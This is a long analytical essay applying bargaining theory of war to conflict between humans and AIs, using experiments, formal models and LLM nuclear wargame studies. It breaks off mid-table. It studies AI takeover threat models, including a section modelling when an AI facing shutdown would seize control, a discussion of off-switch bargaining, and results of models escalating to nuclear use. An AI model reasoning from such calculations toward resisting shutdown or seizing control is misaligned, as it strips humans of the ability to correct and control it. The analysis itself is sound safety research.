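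The numbers used above show why toughness spreads. Suppose the parties always settle in the middle of the range, which is 0.50 at first. If A stops minding the cost of war, the range runs from 0.50 to 0.60, so A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45. If B then stops minding too, its share rises back to 0.50. Each party gains from its own change, but 0.50 is now the only deal left, and the slightest misjudgment leads to a war that leaves each with 0.40.

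*Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) reaches a similar result for small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries. The preferences that survive in such groups lead players to reject some peaceful divisions they would otherwise have accepted, because a player can get ahead by weakening its rivals as well as by gaining something itself.

This supports Barnett's argument to the extent that AIs have no such history. But AI systems may acquire similar preferences in other ways. Besides selection in contests, Clifton mentions learning from human data. An AI that infers what people want from their behaviour may copy biases that make people more aggressive than they would like to be. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes experiments that steered language models towards sadness or disgust. Most of the models then rejected unfair offers more often, as people do in those moods. The models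 may have learned this pattern from descriptions of earlier experiments in their training data, but an opponent would face the same refusals either way.

### Anger that depends on expectations

In 2024 the political scientists Keith Schnakenberg and Carly Wayne published a model in which anger comes from disappointment. Members of two groups take turns choosing a conciliatory or an aggressive act. Hostile members are always aggressive, while friendly ones prefer to match what the other side does. A conciliatory act sometimes looks aggressive by accident, so nobody can be sure whether a particular act was deliberate.

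In the basic model, someone who meets with aggression becomes angry, and anger makes the other side's losses feel like a gain. Their level of anger is how likely a peaceful outcome had seemed multiplied by how likely it is that the aggression was intended. A person who was 90% sure of a peaceful outcome and is 80% sure that the aggression was deliberate has an anger level of 0.72. Someone who gave peace only a 20% chance can't have an anger level above 0.20.

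Permanent conflict is impossible in the model as long as friendly members of the two groups do not start out too suspicious. If both groups were always aggressive, everyone would expect aggression, so it would neither anger anyone nor reveal anything new about the other group. Friendly members would then try conciliation. Permanent conflict becomes possible if people get angry at any aggression, expected or not, and are sensitive enough to it.

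Anger also changes how the other side interprets an attack. When a group is quick to anger, its opponents are readier to forgive its aggression, because it may only have lost its temper. If people believed an AI was free of anger, they would be more likely to take any aggressive act by it as proof of hostility. But a friendly group that becomes more prone to anger experiences more aggression overall, because its own outbursts add more than the extra forgiveness prevents. In the model, replacing an angry party with a calm one therefore reduces aggression, provided that the calm one is no more likely to be hostile.

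The human side can still get angry, and the danger may be greatest after a long peace. In an extension of the model where people know more of the history, a peaceful past raises their expectations, so a bad outcome makes them angrier, even if they are convinced the other side is friendly. People who had relied on helpful AI systems for years might therefore get angrier at a hostile demand from one than at the same demand from an old enemy. A rational AI that understood this could lower their expectations before making a demand, or compensate them afterwards.

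### Unfair offers from people and computers

People may not feel the same anger towards a machine. Most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, as in a war that destroys the whole prize, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer. Yet people reject offers of about 20% roughly half the time. Their anger helps them in one sense, because it makes low offers less profitable than an even split. A proposer who offers $2 out of $10 keeps $8 half the time, or $4 on average, compared with $5 from an even split.

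In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to ten offers that seemed to come from human partners and the same ten from a computer. The participants accepted every even split, but they rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust. This activity was stronger when the participant went on to reject the offer.

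Later experiments found gaps of different sizes. In *Money talks*, 28 people rejected 34% of proposals from humans and 18% of those from computers. The 44 participants in *I'm Worth More than That* felt angrier about unfair offers from people than from computers, but rejected them only slightly more often, and the difference could be due to chance. *There's Something about a Fair Split* found rejection rates of 33.2% when a human proposer chose the unfair offer and 30.5% when a computer made the choice instead. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, responders accepted 52% of human offers and 53% of computer offers.

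People may reject unfair offers mainly to hurt whoever made them. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, participants rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game, but only 6.5% in a version where the proposer keeps the money even after a rejection. This motive gives people little reason to reject an offer from a computer, which loses nothing if they do. But an AI with its own goals and resources would have much to lose, so people may be less willing to accept unfair offers from it than from laboratory computers.

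### Bargaining with language models

Experiments with language models, or with players whom participants take to be AIs, show more consistently that people offer less to an AI than to a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for a real participant. In the ultimatum game, people offered an average of 4.53 points when ChatGPT would respond and 4.81 when a human would, a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 49% of the time with ChatGPT and 56% with a human. When they did not know which they faced, they behaved much as they did towards people.

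The label alone can have this effect. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, asked groups of three to divide 12 points, which any two players could do by agreeing on a split. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AIs to the other players. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18% less (0.44 standard deviations). Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Most of the gap in earnings arose because players labelled as AIs got worse terms, rather than because they were left out of deals. The gap was about as large when the AI supposedly acted for a human, and it showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

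The evidence on how people respond to an AI's offers is mixed. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded very slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person, at least 4.17 points compared with 4.12. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally treated algorithms and humans alike, but gave up more money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human. Whitehead, in *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, reports that when three researchers at University College Dublin offered people $0.10 out of $1, people were more willing to accept it from an AI than from a person. According to TechRound, the researchers found that people see AI as guided by reason and humans as guided by emotion. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examined social norms and found that people consider it equally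 appropriate to reject a low offer from an AI or a human.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing replacement directly. Its 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargained over 100 points against each other or against GPT-5.4, with up to three offers and a penalty for delay. Their opening offers averaged 41.7 points to humans and 38.2 to the AI. They accepted 85.3% of unfair opening offers from humans and 86.0% from the AI. Bargaining broke down completely in 8.5% of rounds between two humans, but only 1.9% of rounds between a human and the AI.

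The lower breakdown rate is what Barnett would predict, but it is weak evidence that rationality was the reason. Each group had only 26 people, so a few difficult individuals could account for most of the failures. GPT-5.4 also bargained rather generously. It nearly always opened by offering 40 points, when a purely selfish player facing another selfish player would have offered 16.

GPT-5.4 also did not behave like a player who cares only about points. It rejected 41 of the 260 opening offers it received, and in 40 of these cases it then proposed terms that would have left it with less than the offer it had rejected. People rejected 18 of the AI's opening offers, all of which were worth more to them than their own counteroffers.

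A more strictly rational party might reach agreement less often. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), programs that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule and tried to maximise their gains often rejected offers, while language models accepted most of them. Humans made concessions out of fairness, so fairness can lead people to settle as well as to refuse.

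Anger depends on what people expect, so their expectations matter too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average won. If every player reasons perfectly and expects the same of the others, they all pick 0. The students picked 29 on average against people and 23 against two language models, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The models, early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, both picked 50. Students who picked 0 against them often said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. By contrast, Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people.

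How an AI behaves can close the gap between how people treat it and how they treat humans. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people exchanged messages with a partner before each round of a prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated about as much with AI agents that balanced their own interest against the common interest as they did with humans. They cooperated less with agents that always cooperated (by 0.52 standard deviations) and less still with selfish ones (by 0.97). People may therefore be more likely to exploit an AI that never defends its interests.

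### What small stakes leave out

These experiments isolate motives well. When two people see the same offer and only the label differs, any difference in their responses must come from the label. The results show that some people will pay to punish unfairness and that many give less to an AI.

These experiments are much less informative about how strong these motives would be in a war, because a responder who rejects $2 loses only $2. People reject fewer unfair offers when the stakes are higher. In *Money talks*, they rejected 56% of unfair offers when the sums were small and 38% when they were larger. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 916 people played for between 20 and 20,000 rupees, and responders rejected low offers less often as the sums rose.

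Feelings may matter more in war than the high-stakes experiments suggest. The experiments increased how much money participants lost by refusing, but the offence was always a poor share of money that nobody had earned. In a real conflict the offence can grow too, from an unfair demand to the deaths of relatives. The person who decides on war may also lose little from it, as Lehmann's leader does. And no participant had reason to fear that the AI they were bargaining with might take over their country.

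### The dispute over shared values

If people give less to AIs, then empathy between humans might be one reason human disputes usually end peacefully. In the exchange with Barnett, Wei Dai argued that because humans often go to war, their empathy and altruism must contribute something to the present relative peace. Barnett replied that this does not follow, because people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. He thought other changes, such as greater wealth and more trade, could explain the difference. Wei Dai answered that without empathy there would probably have been more wars, both then and now.

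Barnett's reply is a good objection to the claim that empathy explains the decline of war, but Wei Dai made a different claim. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of serious disputes led to war in 1500 and 5% do today, and that without empathy the figures would have been 30% and 10%. If empathy stayed the same over that period, it can't explain the fall from 20% to 5%, but removing it today would still double the risk from 5% to 10%.

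Barnett is right that peace is possible in economic models of war without any shared values, but with empathy, the parties can misjudge their odds of winning by more and still avoid war. Neither Barnett nor Wei Dai offered evidence of how much this matters between states. Empathy can also make war more likely, since sympathy for the dead on one's own side increases anger at the enemy.

Replacing a human party with an AI could therefore remove some emotions that cause wars and some that prevent them. It may also change how the remaining humans feel. Suppose war has a material cost of 0.10 for each of two human states, and each also counts half of the other's harm as its own, so that its felt cost is 0.15. An AI with the same material cost then replaces one of the states. It has no feelings about the humans, and they have no sympathy for it. In some disputes, an incident also makes the human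 parties angry enough to value punishing the other side at 0.18. The table gives the highest sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning at which a deal is still possible.

| State of the dispute | Two human states | A human state and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Human parties angry | 0.94 | 1.02 |

In calm disputes, replacement makes war more likely. If the estimates add up to 1.25, the two human states can still reach a deal, but the human state and the AI can't. In angry disputes, the two human states fight even when they agree about the odds, while the human state and the AI can barely settle. The overall effect depends on how often disputes turn angry, how far the parties misjudge their chances, and what the AI wants. For example, an equally rational AI that gave harm to humans half the weight of harm to itself would raise both figures in the right-hand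 column by 0.05.

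## Shifting power, broken promises and limits on war

Two parties can go to war because the balance of power between them is about to change, even if they agree on who would win, feel no anger and make no mistakes. The side that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, and the weakening side would like to accept. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that this fails because both sides know the promise will be worthless once the balance has shifted. If the weakening side attacks first for this reason, political scientists call it a preventive war.

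### Why the declining side attacks

Suppose A is gaining power and B is losing it. They have to divide a prize worth 1 now and another worth 1 later, and A makes the offers. B would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.2 later. A war at either time lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war now takes both prizes.

- If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
- If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole first prize, worth 1. Later, B would expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so A offers 0.1 and B accepts. Peace is worth at most 1.1 to B.

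B therefore fights, although a deal could leave both sides better off. If B got 0.7 of each prize, B would end up with 1.4 and A with 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 A expects from the war. But when the time came to divide the second prize, A would get 0.3 under the deal and could expect 0.7 by fighting. B knows this, so it can't rely on A's promise to accept the smaller share.

A smaller shift does not cause war. If B's later chance of winning is 0.5, A will have to offer B 0.4 of the second prize. Peace can then be worth up to 1.4 to B, and A can secure peace by giving B 0.9 of the first prize. In this example, peace is possible whenever B's later chance is at least 0.4.

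The outcome also depends on who makes the final offer. If B made it in the original case, B could keep 0.3 of the second prize instead of 0.1, and the best peace would be exactly as good as war.

Fearon models a dispute that continues forever, with the rising side making a demand in every period. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the rising side's chance of winning now and *p*<sub>2</sub> its chance from the next period on. Let *c*<sub>B</sub> be the declining side's cost of war, and *δ* the value it places on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. The declining side attacks at once if

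*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)²

If *δ* is 0.95 and the rising side's chance of winning increases only from 0.50 to 0.55, the declining side attacks unless its losses from fighting would exceed nine times the value of one period's prize. It has so little to lose by attacking because the rising side would keep everything that avoiding war saves.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even if the declining side makes the offers. War follows if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting increases from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and both sides care enough about the future, this happens when the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). The threshold is 25 percentage points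 if war destroys 20% of the prize, but about 2 points if it destroys 2%. As with disagreement about the odds, the danger is greatest when the stakes are large relative to the damage.

None of this requires either side to fear an attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would later have to accept. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, and thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

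### Foresight on each side

B fights in this example only because it looks ahead. Suppose a short-sighted party cares about both prizes but considers only the current one when deciding. A short-sighted B would accept 0.6 of the first prize, because it would expect only 0.6 from fighting for that prize alone. A short-sighted A would offer exactly 0.6, without realising that a far-sighted B needs more. The table shows the outcome of each pairing.

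| Who looks ahead | B's later chance of winning is 0.5 | B's later chance of winning is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Peace | Peace |
| Only A, the rising side | Peace | Peace |
| Only B, the declining side | War | War |
| Both | Peace | War |

Replacing a short-sighted B with a rational party can turn peace into war, and Barnett's argument leaves out this kind of case. But an AI would more often be A, the rising side. In that position, its foresight never causes a war and sometimes prevents one, because a far-sighted A sees that it must give up 0.9 of the first prize instead of 0.6. This supports Barnett, although peace may leave the humans much worse off than war would. A short-sighted B whose later chance is 0.2 gets 0.7 in total, but could have expected 1.3 from a war.

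Replacing A with a rational agent that has the same aims can also cause a war if the original A always kept its word, even when it could gain by breaking it. B could trust the original A's offer of 0.7 of each prize. The replacement would break that promise once it was strong enough, so B would fight now. The replacement counts as a change in rationality only if the original A kept its word out of fixed habit, rather than because it valued honesty for its own sake.

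### AI as the rising side

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AIs to grow stronger relative to humans:

- Developers can improve models fairly predictably by using more data and computing power.
- Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow.
- AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next.

Fast growth is more dangerous than slow growth because it leaves the declining side less time to find allies or reach an agreement. Its leaders may also take the speed of the change as a sign of how far their rival will eventually pull ahead.

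Sometimes the dispute is about the sources of power. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states divide territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. The side gaining territory keeps asking for a little more, and the other keeps agreeing. War can break out if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would make one side much stronger.

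For AI, Goldstein's two examples are the right to self-improve and the off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power to the AI. The territorial model offers more hope, since humans could allow improvement in small steps. This would avoid war but leave humans weaker at each new negotiation. An off-switch is more like the mountain pass. If humans can shut down the whole system, the AI depends on their goodwill, and if they can't, they have lost their main means of control. A compromise might let humans shut down some of an AI's data centres but not others.

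In the exchange with Barnett, Wei Dai asked how humans who agreed to peace would know that the AI would not take everything from them once it was stronger. AIs might devise a workable guarantee, but humans might be unable to tell whether it was a trick. Two AIs might reassure each other by inspection, but humans would find it much harder to check an AI.

Wei Dai added that the safeguards must not use up everything that peace saves. Powell describes wars that begin because deterrence uses up more than that. Suppose two evenly matched sides each have to spend 0.15 per period to deter the other. Over two periods, an even split of both prizes is worth 2 × (0.5 − 0.15) = 0.7 to each. A war now is worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 to each, because fighting takes 0.1 but the winner no longer has to deter anyone. Both sides prefer war, even though neither is gaining power relative to the other. If humans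 had to monitor an AI indefinitely, the resources spent on monitoring could have the same effect.

A rising side can avoid being attacked by limiting its own strength. Fearon gives the example of European states that gained territory and let their rivals make matching gains. An AI could accept a cap on its computing power or leave chip factories under human control. Goldstein also recommends slowing the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving one another. Such limits can work even if humans don't trust the AI's intentions, but only if humans can verify the limits.

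Human states face the same problem with each other, so they could go to war over AI before any AI is a party to the conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the risk of war is significant when one state comes close to building superintelligence, because its rivals could not trust it to keep any agreement once it had superintelligence.

### When the AI expects to be shut down

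An AI can be the declining side too. If humans plan to shut it down or retrain it, its chance of resisting may be better now than later. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice. The AI earns a reward *r* in every period it runs, and humans shut it down with probability *p* in each period. It can end that risk by taking control, at a one-off cost *C*. If *γ* is the weight the AI gives to each period relative to the one before, its options are worth:

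- cooperating: *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))
- taking control: *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

If *γ* is 0.99 and humans have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down in each period, cooperating is worth about 50*r* to the AI and taking control is worth 99*r* − *C*. The AI therefore takes control unless *C*, its loss from doing so, is more than about 49*r*. Saklakov also proves that peace cannot last if the AI loses nothing by taking control, because humans who foresee the danger will try to shut it down first.

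The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. Even if an attempt has no other downside, the AI in this example should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 51%. If humans have only a 0.1% chance of shutting it down in each period, that threshold rises to about 92%.

Saklakov also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, which rules out bargaining. In a real dispute, humans could offer to reduce that risk in return for cooperation, and if it fell to zero, the AI would have no reason to take control. But the AI would have to believe that humans would keep the deal. On the other hand, the model may underestimate the danger, because its AI earns the same reward before and after a takeover and gains none of the resources that humans control.

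### Property and contracts for AIs

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes changing the law so that humans and AIs both gain more from peace. AI systems are currently property, and their owners may delete or retrain them at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the old AI has good reason to resist. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either attack to disable the other for good or leave the other alone.

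| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

These payoffs assume that attacking is much better than being attacked. Fearon shows that such an advantage can rule out every stable division of a prize. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, but whichever strikes first wins 65% of the time, and war costs each side 0.1. Each then expects 0.55 from striking first, so no division of a prize worth 1 gives both sides enough to keep them from attacking. But Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has caused wars by itself. Europe's leaders had extreme views about the value of striking first in 1914, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons before that summer. A prisoner's dilemma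 may therefore be too pessimistic a starting point. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans would still exploit the AI but less harshly, leaving it with 1,500 and themselves with 3,500. The AI would obey, because attacking would yield only 1,000. But this result is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to leave the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, so they keep less than 3,000. If the AI obeyed, humans would then do better to leave it alone, but if they left it alone, it would attack them. The AI would also find such rights hard to trust, because everything they give it comes at humans' expense, and humans might later take them away.

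Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that courts can enforce, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Both sides would gain from each deal, and a war would end the trade. They do not suggest a contract to keep the peace, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue to enforce it.

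We can extend the table by supposing that future trade adds 3,000 to what each side gets from peace, making it 6,000. Attacking a peaceful opponent still yields 5,000, so neither side wants to break the peace. But mutual attack remains stable too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade adds 5,000, that threshold falls to 25%, so more trade reduces the trust needed for peace but doesn't remove the need for it.

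Barnett similarly argues that legal rights would give AIs less reason to deceive people and would let both sides gain from trade. He gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If its abilities were roughly human, it would probably get more paperclips by working and buying them than by theft or violence, which could get it shut down.

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to trade also avoid the problem of shifting power. In the two-period example, this is true only if the trade is valuable enough. Suppose trade gives each side 0.2 in every peaceful period and ends if they fight. Peace can then be worth 1.4 to B, more than the 1.3 it expects from war, so trade prevents the war. But A can still claim the entire second prize, because B would rather keep trading than fight for an expected 0.1. If trade is worth only 0.05 to each side per period, peace is worth at most 1.15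 to B, so B still fights.

Critics doubt that humans would have enough to sell. In a discussion of the forum post *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that humans might still be better at producing some things, or have a comparative advantage in them. Comparative advantage means that an AI that does everything better can still gain by leaving some tasks to humans and spending its time where it is most productive, as long as its time is scarce.

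Comparative advantage does not guarantee that humans can earn a living. An AI may gain something from human labour but gain more by using the humans' land and energy to run copies of itself. Humans then have to rely on the losses the AI would suffer in removing them. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of 1% of the prize by fighting, it will leave humans at most 2%. That share shrinks as the AI's chance of winning rises and its losses from fighting fall, as Byrnes warned in his reply to Barnett.

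### Why AIs might respect human property

Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, has a different answer for humans who have nothing to sell. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), he argues that AIs with property would protect human property to keep their own safe. The other 49 American states could easily win a war against Alaska, and he asks why they don't amend the constitution and take its wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. He thinks the main reason is that nobody's property would then seem safe, and people would stop working and investing.

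Assadi's argument works only if there are many different AIs and none can be sure of staying ahead of the others. Daniel Filan, interviewing him in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objected that AIs could take property only from those who no longer produce anything, which would leave productive AIs with nothing to fear. Assadi replied that today's productive AIs will probably become obsolete too, and will want to keep what they have saved. This reply assumes that AI will keep progressing and that AIs will foresee their own obsolescence. Better reasoning therefore makes peace more likely here, whereas in the two-period example it made the declining side attack.

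Assadi's historical evidence is less convincing. He cites Soviet Russia after 1917, where the government seized most land and factories and industrial output fell by about 80%. But the country was also in a civil war, and the seizures affected almost everyone, so we can learn little from them about seizures that target a single, easily recognised group. Assadi also argues that the United States significantly harmed itself by taking Cherokee land, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers. Yet white Americans' property remained fairly secure. AIs might likewise agree that only humans' property can be taken.

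Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly overtakes everyone else, or if AIs can coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules. He puts the chance of a rapid, software-driven takeoff at 5–10%. He also discusses Tasmania, where British settlers fought and removed a much less technologically advanced people who shared no legal system with them. He therefore thinks humans would be safer if AIs joined the existing economy gradually.

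Humans and AIs might also jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI designed to enforce an agreement between them. Assadi points out that one party could hide a weakness in the bot, and that a less sophisticated party might be unable to check it. As the less sophisticated party, humans would face the same problem that Wei Dai raised.

### Keeping a war limited

If a war starts, both sides may still gain from limiting it. They might spare cities, avoid certain weapons or keep the fighting to one region. Goldstein represents the choice with these payoffs, listing A's first.

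| | B limits the war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **A fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back while its opponent does not gets its worst outcome. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. A's expected payoff is 0.4*q* from restraint and 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.2*q*, from total war. Restraint is therefore better for A only if *q* is above 0.5.

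Better reasoning does not settle what *q* should be, because either restraint or total war is rational if both parties expect it. To arrive at the same expectation, they need what Schelling called a focal point, a line or rule that stands out to both sides. When he asked people to name the same positive number without consulting each other, they tended to choose 1. In war, a coastline, a national border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as a focal point.

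Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would share few such lines. Most focal points depend on symmetry. For example, each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and a ban on biological weapons might protect only the humans. Its data centres might be inside human cities, where humans could hardly attack them without killing other humans. Even the rule of responding in kind stops working if neither side can tell which actions are equivalent.

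Suppose a human government thinks another state is 60% likely to show restraint, because both know the usual conventions, but thinks an AI is only 40% likely to. Against the state, restraint is worth 0.24 and total war 0.22, so the government limits the war. Against the AI, restraint is worth 0.16 and total war 0.18, so the government fights a total war, even if the AI is rational and would have preferred a limited one. An AI that foresees this will fight a total war as well.

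Fearon doubts that this kind of problem causes wars. He argues that two states could easily solve it by talking if coordination were their only difficulty. Talking would help, but in Goldstein's game a promise of restraint is weak evidence that a side will hold back. A side that plans total war gets 0.3 if its opponent holds back and 0.1 if it does not, so it would make the same promise. An AI trained on human writing would know what the Geneva Conventions are and why people treat nuclear weapons as a special case. Goldstein may therefore overstate how few focal points the two sides would share, though knowing a rule is not enough if following it protects only one side.

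A lack of focal points could make war less likely to start. If both sides expect a limited war, which is worth 0.4 to each, each will insist on at least 0.4. If they expect total war, each will accept as little as 0.1, which makes agreement much easier. The greater danger is that both sides start a war expecting to limit it and then find that they can't. Barnett could therefore be right that war is no more likely with an AI and still underestimate the expected harm.

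Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetries in advance. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate. Governments could give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides had a border to respect. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for published "price lists". These might match each human city with a cluster of AI computers, so that each side knew what the other would destroy in return for an attack. To make the threat credible, each side would have to leave something valuable exposed, but an AI that could copy itself elsewhere might have little to lose.

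## Whether rationality is the main difference between the two sides

Any real AI would differ from the human government it replaced in more than how well it reasons. Barnett's third premise sets those other differences aside. That is a good approximation only if human governments are irrational enough for better reasoning to matter, and if the AI reasons better than they do but differs little in anything else that affects bargaining.

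### How rational states are

In *How States Think* (2023), the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states usually act rationally in foreign policy. They call a decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how international politics works and if policymakers reached it through real deliberation. A rational decision can therefore end in disaster. They count Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as rational, but not the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

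This standard is looser than maximising expected utility. A government can meet it and still be badly wrong about its chance of winning, as Friedman's overconfident officials might be. In the bargaining model, an error of a given size has the same effect however carefully the government arrived at it. So even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right, wars caused by incompatible estimates remain possible, and a more accurate party could prevent some of them. Deliberation protects better against passions and fixed strategies than against mistaken estimates, because it gives anger time to pass and lets advisers question a bad strategy.

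Political scientists have mostly used psychology to explain departures from rationality. Some blame motivated reasoning for the Iraq War and for the United States being unprepared to rebuild Iraq. In *Homo Diplomaticus*, Rathbun, Kertzer and Paradis (2017) ask instead which people behave as rational models predict. They expected strategic rationality to require caring mainly about one's own gains and wanting to understand a situation accurately. They measured these traits with questionnaires, including one on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and had participants play a bargaining game. They also studied the archives of German foreign policy in the 1920s.

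In both settings, even purely self-interested people differed in how well they adapted to the situation, particularly to the distribution of power, and those with a stronger drive to understand adapted better. In the supplementary results of Rathbun and colleagues, the most strategic offers in the game came from self-interested players who enjoyed thinking. A deal in the bargaining model requires this kind of adaptation, with a party demanding more when it is strong and conceding more when it is weak.

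If leaders differ this much in rationality, human history already includes many cases in which a careful strategist faced a careless one. This supports Barnett's argument, because some of the relative peace among humans would have held between such mismatched leaders. The support is limited, since the gap between two human leaders may be much smaller than the gap between a human and an AI.

It also means that replacing a state with an AI would reduce the risk of war by less. In the earlier model of errors, two states with independent errors of typically 0.15 and war costs of 0.1 each fail to find a deal 17% of the time. If their typical error is only 0.05, they fail about 0.2% of the time, so replacing one of them with a party that made no errors would remove almost no risk. The other differences between an AI and the state it replaces would then matter far more than its reasoning.

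### Language models in simulated crises

The AIs available for study are language models, and the first experiments on how they handle crises were alarming. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in wargames. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and had no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

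Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more violent one to represent accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

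These rates are weaker evidence of bad judgment than they seem, because the rules reward escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more violent action gains territory from the other, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. The bargaining model predicts peace because war destroys something that the parties could have shared, but Payne's players are competing for a win that they can't divide. An AI model that keeps escalating may therefore be responding rationally to the rules.

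In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back from escalating, recognised that opponents were exploiting its restraint, and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak on an escalation scale that runs to 1,000 rose from 175 to 900. Payne suspects that the restraint comes from training on human ratings of the model's answers, but can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. A dislike of escalation is a preference, not an error, so GPT-5.2 may have reasoned well towards a goal other than winning. The games with deadlines also used particular scenarios, which makes the effect of the deadlines hard to isolate.

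*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reduces the problem to one decision. A model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that cannot retaliate. The prompt tells the model that its leaders expect it to win, and a nuclear launch guarantees victory. Touchent tested nine models, 30 times in each condition. The table shows how often five of them launched.

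| Model | Even contest, English | Already winning, English | Already winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
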